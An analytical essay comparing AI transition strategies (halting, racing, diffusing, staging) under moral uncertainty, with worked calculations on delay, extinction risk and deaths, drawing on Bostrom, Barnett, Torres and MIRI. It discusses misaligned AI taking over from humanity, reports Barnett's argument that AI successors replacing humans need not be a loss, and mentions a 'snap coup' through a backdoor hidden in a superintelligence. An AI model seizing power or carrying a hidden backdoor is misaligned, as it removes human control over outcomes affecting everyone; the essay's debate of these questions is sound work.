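# Choosing an AI transition strategy under moral uncertainty

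## Three kinds of AI plan and four kinds of values

An AI transition strategy is a plan for the years in which superintelligent AI arrives. It covers whether to build superintelligence, how fast, and who should control it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a prohibition, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Most strategies respond to the danger of misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as an AI system's propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole.

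Some AI strategies would stop development, some would rush one country to superintelligence, and some would spread the technology as widely as possible. Their supporters disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is and, usually less loudly, about what matters: the people now alive, everyone who might ever live, their own country, or the freedom of individuals. A planner who cannot tell which of these deserves the most weight faces moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral view is right, but still has to pick a strategy.

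### A ten-year delay

Suppose that a planner could delay superintelligence by ten years, and that the extra safety work would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 20% to 15%. These percentages are invented, but the number of people who would die during the delay can be estimated from real data. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million deaths for 2025 and report projections in which the yearly number keeps rising as the world ages. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates 170,000 deaths a day, which is about the same rate. If we generously assume that a successful superintelligence would end disease and ageing almost at once, a ten-year delay would lead to at least 630 million deaths that it could have prevented.

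With 8.2 billion people alive, launching now means 1.64 billion expected deaths, or 20% of everyone. Waiting means 630 million deaths during the delay, then a 15% chance of losing the remaining 7.57 billion, for an expected total of about 1.77 billion. On a plain count of deaths, the planner should launch now. But if the delay brought the risk down to 10%, the total for waiting would fall to about 1.39 billion, and the planner should wait.

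This calculation is crude. It ignores births during the decade and counts the death of a ninety-year-old the same as the death of a child. More importantly, it leaves out everyone who would be born later. If a catastrophe also prevents thousands of future generations from existing, and if their absence counts as a loss, then five percentage points of extinction risk far outweigh ten years of ordinary deaths, and the planner should wait in both versions of the case. The two answers differ only because the second counts future people, since the assumptions about AI are the same.

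The case also assumes that someone can set the arrival date. Bostrom, whose own models make the same simplification, warns that nobody can, and that an attempt to delay can go wrong in ways that have little to do with the delay itself. Work may move underground or to less scrupulous states. A national-security exemption may shift it from civilian to military hands. Enforcement may require a control apparatus that makes a totalitarian future more likely, or a brief moratorium may become a permanent ban. The planner is therefore choosing between plans that each determine who controls the technology as well as when it arrives.

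### What the plans do

A halt plan stops development of the most capable AI for years, or until stated conditions hold. Control passes to governments, and in practice to whoever inspects the computer chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors that inspectors may be able to find and count. Its backers most fear losing control to a misaligned system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted one such plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, potentially for decades. They concede that the agreement would forgo beneficial AI, open some paths to authoritarian rule and give up the American lead. The *Statement on Superintelligence*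 calls for a prohibition that would be lifted once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

In a race plan, one country or company tries to reach superintelligence first and then uses its lead to set terms for everyone else. Backers of a race most fear that a rival, usually an authoritarian one, will get there before them. The plan makes sense only if the winner can keep control of what it builds, and backers of a halt deny that it can.

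Under a diffusion plan, AI capability and its benefits spread across many firms, states and individuals, while society adapts and builds defences, such as better protection against pandemics and cyberattacks. Nobody controls the technology as a whole, which appeals to supporters because they most fear power being concentrated in a few hands. Many of them also count slower growth and later cures as serious harms. The plan works badly if attack turns out to be much easier than defence.

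Halting, racing and diffusing are the three pure kinds of plan. A staged plan combines elements of them by continuing to develop AI but slowing or pausing at set capability or safety points. Bostrom calls his version "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly to AI with human-level general ability, then pause briefly before deploying it in full, on the theory that safety researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to work on. Under a staged plan, control belongs to whoever interprets the test results and decides when to slow or pause. The worry is that they will pause or proceed on bad evidence, and the plan does little good if they won't change their minds in response to the tests.

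A halt and a staged plan can both stop AI development, but they have different defaults. Under a halt, development stays stopped until someone shows that it is safe to continue, while a staged plan lets development continue until a trigger is met. A moratorium that begins only when systems cross some danger threshold is therefore a staged plan, however strict it is.

### How existing typologies sort the plans

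*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes four scenarios. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the legal and technical means to stop AI development and eventually use them. In a US National Project, the American government races for unilateral control over AI worldwide. Light-Touch is roughly the present situation, with private companies leading development under limited regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival projects, an idea close to the "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

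The MIRI team rates each scenario on loss of control, misuse, war and bad lock-in (the world getting stuck with harmful values or rulers). Off Switch and Halt gets "low" on everything except lock-in, where it gets "mid". The National Project gets "high" on everything except misuse. The team openly favours a halt, and a reader with a different forecast would rate the scenarios differently.

An earlier scheme, from 2024, sorts strategies into Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage and Global Moratorium. In Cooperative Development, national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, who use their lead to build defences that then spread. Strategic Advantage is the race, run by the United States or a small group of allies, and Global Moratorium is the halt. The best choice depends mostly on the time left before transformative AI arrives and the difficulty of alignment (getting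 AI systems to do what people intend). Long timelines and easy alignment favour Cooperative Development. Strategic Advantage becomes more attractive if time is short and cooperation looks unlikely. If alignment is very hard, a moratorium is the only sensible choice unless transformative AI is a long way off.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, sorts experts rather than plans. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain overwhelming military and economic superiority. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace and power of the technology but expect humanity to lose control of it. The replacement doctrine, which is looser, holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning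 the economic or geopolitical order.

The three schemes line up fairly well with the plan types, with some gaps.

| Plan type | Three-way scheme (2024) | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Doctrine in Amadori and colleagues that best fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Global Moratorium | Off Switch and Halt | Extinction |
| Race | Strategic Advantage | US National Project | Dominance |
| Diffusion | Cooperative Development, in its decentralised versions | Light-Touch (nearest) | Replacement (nearest) |
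| Staged | Cooperative Development, in its more regulated versions | No separate scenario | None |
| No match | – | Threat of Sabotage | – |

Light-Touch is the nearest match for diffusion, but the match is imperfect because Light-Touch describes what happens when nobody chooses, whereas a diffusion plan deliberately spreads the technology and invests in accompanying defences. The MIRI team also considers deliberate diffusion and is pessimistic about it because some technologies, especially biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against.

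All three schemes sort plans by forecasts of how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control, and how likely rivals are to cooperate. Values enter less directly. The 2024 scheme explicitly ranks outcomes in an order meant to suit a wide range of ethical and political views. Avoiding extinction and futures in which suffering outweighs flourishing comes first, followed by avoiding mediocre or premature lock-in and leaving room for moral progress. The ranking leaves out the people who die while the world waits. The scheme also starts its comparison of strategies from rough indifference between the three, to isolate the effect of timelines and alignment difficulty. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a libertarian who objects to a moratorium as such, or a nationalist who objects to giving up a lead, does not start from indifference.

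The MIRI grid has a similar gap. It lists "slow AI benefits" as a drawback of halting, but its ratings cover only the four catastrophes. A halt would look less favorable if the grid had a fifth column for deaths from disease and old age during the wait. Whether to add that column, and how much weight to give it, are moral questions that more information about chips or alignment would not answer.

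### Four families of values

The longtermist view gives lives equal weight no matter when they are lived, so survival and the quality of the long-run future outweigh other concerns in most large choices. To a longtermist, buried waste that will poison a thousand people in two thousand years is as bad as waste that will poison a thousand people next week.

On a person-affecting view, what matters is what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating new people has no value for its own sake. If a couple decides not to have a third child, they haven't deprived anyone, however happy the child would have been. But if a child is already on the way, its health matters like anyone else's. Bostrom makes nearly the same distinction between a person-affecting perspective, which covers only the interests of existing people, and an "impersonal" perspective, which covers all possible future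 generations.

Partialist views allow or require people to give extra weight to their own group. For example, most people think a father should pull his daughter out of a river before he helps a stranger's child. The group can be a family, a nation, a generation or a species. Partiality toward one's own species rarely comes up in ordinary ethics, but it matters here because it lets someone prefer a human future to one full of machines that are just as happy.

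Libertarians treat individual rights and freedom from coercion as limits on what any plan may do, whatever it achieves. A surgeon, for example, may not seize a healthy man's organs to save five patients. Libertarians likewise ask whom a plan would force, and to do what, before asking how many lives it would save.

Many people will recognise themselves in more than one of these four kinds of values. Bostrom gives the example of an old person who, on narrow self-interest, should want superintelligence soon because they have little time left, but who would accept a slower timeline for the sake of a beloved grandchild. That is a partialist motive with a person-affecting scope, since the grandchild already exists. People who share the same values can also favour different plans. A nationalist might back a race to beat a rival or a halt to protect compatriots from a disaster.

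### Moral and factual uncertainty

Suppose two planners considering the ten-year delay agree on every fact, including a 20% risk now, a 15% risk after ten years, and 63 million deaths a year in between. One holds a person-affecting view and launches now to minimise expected deaths among people now alive. The other is a longtermist and waits. They could share all the data ever collected on AI safety and still disagree about when to launch.

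Two planners who both hold the person-affecting view can still choose different plans. If one believes that ten years of research would reduce the risk to 15% and the other believes it would reduce it to 10%, the first launches and the second waits. Real forecasts differ by far more than this. The estimates of human extinction from loss of control that Amadori and colleagues quote range from 0%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95%, for MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

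It is therefore risky to infer someone's values from the plan they support. The essay *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* begins with the remark that debates about AI may look like debates over values. It cites the investor Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas behind a campaign "against technology and against life". The language is moral, but someone who thought the risk was close to zero would oppose restrictions under almost any set of values. Someone who supports a halt might be a longtermist, or might just think that everyone alive, herself included, will otherwise be dead in ten years. Bostrom gives related reasons why what people say they want may differ from what would serve them. They may have different beliefs about how risky AI is or how good life afterwards would be, or they may care about future generations. Some want glory or profit, some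 misunderstand their own interests, and some adjust their answers to sound respectable.

The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different treatment. When planners are unsure of a fact, they usually give each possibility a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and average the outcomes weighted by those credences. The ten-year example did this with a 20% chance of catastrophe, which worked because both outcomes were measured in deaths. A planner who gives 0.4 credence to the longtermist view and 0.3 to the libertarian one has no common unit, because longtermists measure plans by trillions of possible lives, while libertarians may give no number at all, only a list of things that nobody may do. Averaging the two views requires an exchange rate, and the choice of rate can decide the result before the planner considers any evidence about AI.

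Moral and factual questions also can't always be separated neatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment without fixing whose intentions a system has to respect, which can vary with the context. An AI that faithfully helped one government subdue all the others would count as aligned by that government's standards and as grossly misaligned by everyone else's. So when two experts give different probabilities for "successful alignment", they may partly disagree about what success would be. Similarly, whether someone rates "bad lock-in" as "mid" or "high" depends on whose idea of bad they have in mind.

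### What each kind of evidence can settle

Moral argument is the most direct evidence about values. It can show what a view implies about delay and whether its supporters can accept that implication. A longtermist may learn that longtermism requires waiting centuries for a tiny gain in safety, and someone with a person-affecting view may learn that it permits a frightening gamble. Such discoveries change the planner's credences but seldom reduce any of them to zero, so the planner usually remains divided.

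Formal models of delay assume one moral view and compute when to launch, given the initial risk, the speed of safety progress and the background risk of death while everyone waits. They can show which input most affects the answer, but not whether the assumed view is right. Bostrom acknowledges this limit in the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted for online discussion. He writes that he had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective as well, but omitted it for length and may never return to it. He adds that the best timeline all things considered depends on factors that the paper leaves out.

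A planner who is unsure which moral view is right can use a theory of decision under moral uncertainty. Some of these theories add up the verdicts of each view, weighted by the planner's credence in it, and others treat the views as parties that bargain or vote. The theories also conflict with one another, so the planner may need a further rule for choosing among them. But if several theories select the same plan from the same plausible inputs, the planner doesn't have to choose between them. A worked calculation can check whether they do, though only for the inputs it uses.

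Surveys measure what people value and how they feel about slowing AI down. A majority can be wrong about ethics, so a poll does not show that a moral view is true. It might still change how much credence a modest planner gives that view, and it helps in judging whether a plan could keep public support for a decade. The answers need careful interpretation because, as Bostrom describes, a respondent who says "slow down" may be expressing a value, making a forecast or trying to seem responsible.

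Published plans show which of the conceivable options are available. A timing model may recommend an eighteen-month pause, but if the available choices are a treaty that lasts for decades and an unrestricted sprint, the planner has to judge those. The plans also show whose interests each one leaves out, sometimes against its backers' intentions. A plan that is nobody's first choice may still be acceptable to a longtermist, a parent, a patriot and a libertarian, and a planner who doubts all four views has a reason to look for it.

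## Longtermist and person-affecting arguments about delay

If waiting ten years would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, a planner should launch now according to a person-affecting view but wait according to a longtermist one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out most of the reasoning behind both answers in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). The paper is about settling space rather than AI, and it begins with an argument for hurrying.

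### From hurry to caution

Bostrom starts from the standpoint of a total utilitarian, for whom the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. The stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so every year before settlement wastes energy that could have kept people alive. Even on these cautious assumptions, if a life lasts about a century, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. A star could power computers performing about 10⁴² operations per second, against roughly 10¹⁷ for a human brain, so if minds can run on computers, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

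The argument depends on the figures being huge, but not on their exact values. It doesn't require utilitarianism either. Someone who cares about friendship, noble character or art would also see an enormous loss, as long as they don't count one person's good for less because many others are doing well, or count later goods for much less than earlier ones.

For a total utilitarian, reducing the risk that nobody ever settles space matters far more than settling it sooner. Bringing settlement forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity, which favors the fastest possible progress. But galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can shift the date of settlement by years or decades at most. If the usable period is one billion years, one percentage point of extra risk of losing all of it is about as bad as losing the first ten million years, so a total utilitarian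 should accept a delay of ten million years to remove that one point. Bostrom gives the figure as over ten million years and sums up the advice as "Minimize existential risk!", where existential risk means the risk of an outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

On these assumptions, a ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of the future. It makes up for that loss if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by even one in a hundred million, and the planner's delay in the example lowers it by five in a hundred.

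Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" in 2003 to mean the loss caused by delay. According to the *astronomical waste* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, writers now often use it to mean the loss that extinction would cause. In a debate about AI, the phrase may therefore refer to a reason to hurry or a reason to wait.

### The premises behind waiting

The argument holds even if the future is much shorter than a billion years. If humanity can expect only another 10,000 years after a safe transition, a ten-year delay loses a thousandth of that future, and a five-point reduction in extinction risk still outweighs the loss by more than fifty to one. In the example, delay stops being the better choice only if the expected future shrinks to about 170 years, or if the planner discounts later lives by more than about 0.6% a year. Bostrom says that his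 first step, which holds that delay loses an enormous amount of value, would survive some discounting. Discounting weakens the second step more, because it reduces the value of the distant future that makes extinction so bad. Utilitarians usually avoid this problem because they refuse to discount well-being at all.

The premise that delay lowers the total risk is much less certain. The maxim does not favour delay for its own sake. A moratorium that became a permanent ban on superintelligence would fit Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, and so would a permanent world dictatorship. If a ten-year halt cut the risk from misaligned AI by five percentage points but raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by six, a longtermist should oppose it.

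A pause could also raise the risk from AI itself. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes how chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that lifting it sets off a sudden jump in AI capabilities that is more dangerous than steady progress would have been. A pause that comes too early may look pointless afterwards, and people would then be less willing to pause when it could help.

Longtermists with identical values can back any of the four kinds of plan, depending on how long they expect alignment to take and whether they worry more about a hostile rival winning or about any single actor winning. Even a one-point change in the probability of a good long-term future matters so much to them that small disagreements about the odds are enough to lead them to different plans.

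### Whether AI successors would carry the value

The longtermist case also assumes that a catastrophe destroys the value of the future. This is clear enough for an asteroid that kills all complex life, but Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, argues that it is not clear for AI.

Barnett breaks what he calls the standard case for delay into two steps. The first is that tiny cuts in existential risk outweigh faster progress, and the second is that delay gives researchers time to cut the risk from AI. He objects to how these steps are combined. AI systems that replaced humanity would presumably carry on a civilisation of their own, perhaps across many galaxies, and an impartial utilitarian gives weight to any being with well-being or preferences, whatever its species. Unless the successors would have much worse lives than humans, or no experiences at all, their takeover is not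 the loss Bostrom described. Barnett concludes that most supporters of delay are relying on a preference for the human species, which utilitarians have traditionally rejected as arbitrary.

He thinks it would be bad if everyone died. He compares replacement by AI to the way each generation dies and makes room for the next, which he also regards as bad for the people who die. But this is a concern about existing people, and he thinks they mostly stand to gain from speed because of the medicine that advanced AI could bring.

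Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that some prominent longtermists have defined humanity broadly: Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. On definitions like these, a superintelligence could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Two people who agree that humanity must avoid extinction might therefore disagree about whether *Homo sapiens* must survive.

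Barnett grants that a utilitarian could still argue for delay by showing that AI systems would not be conscious or that misaligned ones would cause immense suffering, but he complains that supporters of delay rarely make either argument. He suspects that many of them believe AI systems will be conscious, since they tend to think consciousness depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of.

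Several people replied that AI values would probably be worse than human ones. Children inherit genes and a culture from their parents, so each generation shares most of what the last one cared about. An AI system that took over would share far less of it, and might fill the universe with things that nobody enjoys. Barnett answered that "worse" begs the question if it means worse by human standards. He added that future AI systems won't be random minds, since human data and training methods will shape them, and with so little evidence he thinks they could as easily turn out better. One reply that seems strong is that the systems that would replace humanity in a catastrophe are the ones willing to seize power by force, which is some reason to expect them to be worse than the successors people would choose with more time and care.

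Other critics accepted that AI successors might matter as much as people but still argued for a pause. Developers could use the time to find out which traits make AI systems cooperative and able to form peaceful coalitions, and governments could try to ensure that the first powerful systems don't emerge during a conflict. Some would also use the time to reflect on ethics itself. Barnett replied that the extra time might not be well spent, since developers might use it to tie AI more tightly to existing human prejudices. He also expects a real pause to need heavy surveillance and coercion. He would rather give AI systems legal rights and a peaceful way into society.

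If AI successors would achieve, on average, 90% of the value of a human-guided future, cutting the chance of takeover from 20% to 15% saves half a percentage point of the future's value, compared with five points if they would achieve none. With a billion years ahead, half a point is still worth about five million years of waiting. So a longtermist can support delay without thinking AI successors worthless. The case for delay fails if the successors would on average do as well as humans and waiting would not improve them, and it reverses if they would do better than humans.

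Barnett recommends suspending judgment about whether delay helps. He objects that if a 51% chance that it helps were enough to justify a pause, people would keep switching strategy with every scrap of new evidence. This is a reasonable worry about acting on flimsy estimates, but a total utilitarian who simply maximises expected value can't easily appeal to it. For them, even a slight lean in either direction is decisive, because a ten-year delay in itself loses almost no value. Barnett's distinction between an asteroid and a takeover seems right, and it means that nobody can plug a probability of AI takeover straight into Bostrom's 2003 argument, but it doesn't show that longtermists should be indifferent to delay.

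### Who counts on a person-affecting view

Person-affecting views are based on the idea that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that, on the rival total theory, a choice can be wrong even if it makes things worse for nobody who ever lives. The total theory seems to oblige people, in the philosopher Jan Narveson's words, to make people happy and also to make happy people. It also leads to the "repugnant conclusion" that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Many people adopt a person-affecting view to avoid these results, although it has odd results of its own.

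The narrowest person-affecting view counts only people who are alive now. Extinction is then as bad as eight billion early deaths and the suffering that comes with them, and delay is bad insofar as people die who could have been saved. A planner with this view ignores children born during a ten-year wait, but would count all of them when evaluating the launch again at the end of the wait. The merits of a launch then depend on when someone evaluates it, which is strange.

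A wider version also counts people who will exist whatever the planner chooses, but this adds few people. Who gets born depends on who meets whom and on the exact moment of conception, and any large policy disturbs both. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* gives the example of a carbon policy that changes when and how people are conceived, and so who will exist. A worldwide halt to AI development would surely do the same, as would the arrival of superintelligence. After a generation or so, hardly anyone would be born in both futures. Bostrom made this point in a note to the 2003 paper, with an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, whose later lives a present choice can still affect. For AI, then, the wider version differs from the narrow one mainly by including children who have already been conceived.

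Most people who hold a person-affecting view still think it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer terribly for its whole life. The Asymmetry is the view that there is a strong reason not to create miserable lives, but little or no reason to create happy ones. One way to support it is a view Pummer describes, on which an act is wrong only if somebody would have a complaint about it. Creating a miserable person can then be wrong because that person would have a complaint, but failing to create a happy person isn't wrong, even if they would have been grateful, because they don't exist to complain.

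The Asymmetry makes the far future relevant to the decision again, but only because of the suffering it might contain. On this view, extinction is a loss only to the people who die, and a launch that led to trillions of suffering minds, human or digital, would be far worse. A planner who holds it should care a great deal about whether delay makes vast suffering less likely, and might accept a long delay for that reason even if the risk of extinction stayed the same.

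A planner who counts only bad future lives has some reason to welcome extinction once the dying is over, because an empty future contains no misery. The planner can avoid this awkward result by letting happy lives offset miserable ones in the same future, while still denying that happy lives are a reason to create a future. Torres calls the belief that non-existence would be better "pro-extinctionism" and finds that almost none of its supporters would accept killing as a means to extinction.

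### What extinction adds to eight billion deaths

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. People who hold what Torres calls equivalence views, which include many person-affecting views, think extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is. People who hold further-loss views, including longtermists, think the condition is bad too.

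In one of Torres's scenarios, a superintelligence harms nobody but persuades everyone, with honest arguments, to stop having children, and humanity dies out over the next 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view would have no objection. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit made the related claim that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far larger than the difference between peace and the 99% catastrophe.

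This affects what a planner should pay for. A longtermist would place enormous value on a refuge that lets 10,000 people survive an AI catastrophe and rebuild. On a person-affecting view, its value is the 10,000 lives it would save, which is a good reason to build it but not to spend a large part of the world's income on it.

Person-affecting planners need not take extinction lightly. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still thinks people have very strong reasons to prevent an extinction-level catastrophe. The last generation might also suffer in ways that the victims of ordinary disasters do not. If people knew that everyone was about to die, they would lose the comfort of thinking their children, their work or their country would continue. Torres traces this idea to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*. This extra suffering counts on a person-affecting view,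 so the death toll alone may understate how bad a slow or foreseen extinction would be.

Barnett offers a thought experiment on the other side. In the first scenario, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia, then dies painlessly and is replaced by sentient aliens. In the second, everyone lives two more brutal years, then dies in pain and is replaced by new humans. He suspects that most people would choose the first, and he is probably right. That choice would show a limit to what most people would sacrifice for the species, but not that they give it no weight, because the second scenario is so horrible for the people in it.

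### Speed, and who benefits from it

In one of the two branches of the person-affecting argument in *Astronomical Waste*, nobody alive in 2003 lives long enough to share in a far better future. Extinction would then take about 40 years from each of those six billion people, a loss Bostrom puts in the same rough range as poverty, hunger and disease. On this branch, a person-affecting utilitarian should treat extinction as a very important concern that doesn't override all the others.

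But he doesn't think anyone can be sure of that condition. Technological forecasts have such a poor record that he considers it overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough in time for people now alive below about 1%. If extra centuries of healthy life don't lose value as they are added, even a 1% chance of them could be worth an astronomical amount. It then matters that people now alive, and not only humanity, survive to enjoy a better future, so speed becomes a goal alongside safety.

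The case for launching now depends partly on whether a successful superintelligence would save the people who are now dying. In the ten-year example, launching now leads to fewer expected deaths over the decade only if success would immediately prevent more than about three-quarters of ordinary deaths. If it prevented none of them, launching now would mean about 2.14 billion expected deaths, against 1.77 billion for waiting. A slow rollout of new medicine helps the case for waiting less than it might seem to, because a ten-year delay pushes the whole rollout back by ten years. It matters more whether superintelligence would eventually defeat ageing and most diseases for people now alive. Bostrom finds this realistic, but nobody can test it in advance.

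Critics of the person-affecting case for speed point out a troubling consequence of its second premise, that extra centuries keep their value. Earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. A modest version of the view escapes this objection because it holds that a slim chance of a longer life isn't worth a large risk of death. The objection is harder to escape if a 1% chance of a billion good years outweighs an ordinary lifetime.

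Even planners who accept both premises have to ask whose interests they are serving. In the ten-year example, launching now gives everyone an 80% chance of reaching the world after a successful launch. Waiting gives each person an 85% chance multiplied by their own chance of surviving the decade, so the two options are equal for someone with a 94% chance of surviving it. A 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he turns 45, according to 2019 actuarial figures, so his chance of surviving the decade is above 94% and he should want to wait. An 85-year-old with a one-in-three chance of surviving the decade has a 28% chance of reaching that world if everyone waits, and should want to launch now.

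If 630 million of 8.2 billion people die during the decade, the average person has a 92% chance of surviving it, just under the threshold, which is why the plain count of deaths favoured launching. But deaths are concentrated among the old, so most individuals are probably above the threshold. A planner who adds up everyone's interests could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who follows what most people's interests favour, even with the same figures.

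Health and comfort also affect how long a wait people would accept. Someone who is ill or desperately poor has less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from a success than someone whose life is already good. Concern for relatives narrows the difference between age groups. Grandparents may accept a longer wait for their grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom points out in his 2026 paper that young people also love their parents and grandparents and may accept a shorter wait for them. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

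### Priority for the worse off

Unlike utilitarians, prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom uses this idea to argue for a faster AI transition than a neutral person-affecting calculation would recommend. The worse off have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble, and many of the sick and old would die before the odds improved.

People in poor countries tend to have less time to wait than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average. Bostrom argues that the difference in age doesn't make up for the difference in lifespan. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in the average years that living people have left is smaller, but it still favors the rich.

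Prioritarians also have to decide what makes a person badly off in length of life. Counting the years someone has left makes the old badly off and strengthens the argument for speed, while counting the years already lived makes the young badly off and weakens it. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a therapy that would let the recipient live to 50. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far.

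A third measure is the total length of a person's life, which gives the two patients equal claims. In rich countries this also tends to favour speed, because young people can expect decades of medical progress and so will probably live longer in total than most of today's old people. But in poor countries many children die early, and Bostrom doesn't think the overall result is clear.

The prioritarian argument depends on the worse off receiving the benefits. Everyone would share the risk of extinction equally, but access to rejuvenation might depend on wealth or citizenship. If the poor couldn't get the treatments for decades, a rushed launch would expose them to the full danger for a much smaller gain, and a prioritarian would have a reason to wait. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he sets such questions aside in his paper. A prioritarian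 could support a fast plan that guarantees wide access and oppose an equally fast one that doesn't. On this view, some race plans are worse than diffusion plans.

### The full cup

Some people think that dying at 30 is a tragedy but dying at 90 is not. Bostrom calls one version of this view the "full cup" stance. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond 70 adds little, like pouring more water into a full cup. The stance resembles the "fair innings" idea in medical ethics, that everybody deserves a normal lifespan. But fair innings is about fairness between people, and a normal lifespan could grow as people lived longer. The full cup stance is about how much the years are worth to the person who lives them.

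Adopting it would make the best wait considerably longer. Centuries of extra life would lose most of their value, so a successful launch would offer less, although better quality of life would still matter. The young would become the badly off group, since they can't be sure of reaching 70. An early launch would put their remaining decades at risk, while the old would have little to lose.

Bostrom thinks much of the stance's appeal comes from confusing age with the things that usually come with it. Old age today often means illness, pain, loneliness and the deaths of friends. A superintelligence that restored youthful health would remove many of these, and he sees no reason why further years should then stop being valuable. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom were willing to give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for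 excellent health. The people who would make decisions on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live. When researchers asked the survivors again a year later, they were willing to give up even less.

This is good evidence against the claim that life beyond 70 has little value to the person living it, since these patients valued it even in poor health. It is weak evidence about the value of a second or fifth century, which nobody has experienced. It also does little to challenge the moral part of the full cup stance, because an 85-year-old's life may be precious to her and it may still be wrong to put a child's first 70 years at risk to extend it. People who think so can agree with Bostrom about what superintelligence could do for old people and still want a longer delay than he does.

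## Partialist and libertarian arguments about delay and control

Longtermists and people with a person-affecting view disagree about who counts, but most of them agree that everyone who counts should count equally. Partialists reject that, so they care about who ends up controlling the technology as well as when it arrives. Libertarians, who object to coercion, also have reason to ask whom a plan would endanger without their consent.

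### Nation, family, generation and species

Nationalists don't have to favor racing, though people usually appeal to national partiality when they argue for it. Even a planner who gives no weight to foreigners has to count the danger to compatriots, since a misaligned superintelligence would kill them too. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to the nation, a rival's win 0.2 and a catastrophe 0. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, and the nation wins 60% of the time when catastrophe is avoided, racing is worth 0.51. If a verified agreement to go slower would cut the risk to 15%, the nationalist should prefer it whenever the shared outcome is worth more than 0.6. These numbers are invented, and game models of national self-interest offer a more careful analysis.

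A national victory might also leave power with very few citizens. Amadori and colleagues describe the possibility of a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overthrows their own government, perhaps through a backdoor an engineer hid in the system. A nationalist who took this seriously would want strong domestic checks on the project before it succeeded. Those checks would slow it down and make it more like a staged plan.

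Partiality toward family can favour speed or delay, depending on who is in the family. Suppose a family consists of two young children, their mother and her elderly mother. The children are almost certain to survive a ten-year wait, while the mother has a 97% chance and the grandmother a 50% chance. On the earlier assumptions, launching now gives each of them an 80% chance of reaching the world after a successful launch, so the expected number who reach it is 3.2. If everyone waits, the expected number is about 2.9. Waiting would be slightly better without the grandmother, but with her in the family, the mother should prefer to wait only if she gives each child about three and a half times the weight she gives herself or the grandmother.

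Public appeals to family usually come from people who oppose building AGI. The online comment *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* accuses the industry of "recklessly imposing extinction risks on all of our kids". Someone whose father has Alzheimer's disease could make an equally heartfelt appeal for building it faster.

Partiality toward the present generation resembles a person-affecting view, but a generational partialist can accept that future people matter and still think that living people matter more. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, estimates that 100 trillion people will live if humanity lasts another million years at about its present size. In the ten-year example, waiting leads to about 125 million more expected deaths among people now alive, but on this estimate the five-point cut in risk saves five trillion future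 lives in expectation. A planner could value each living person almost 40,000 times as much as each future person and still have to wait. This kind of partiality therefore favours speed only if it is nearly total, or if it permits people to put their own generation first without comparing expected lives.

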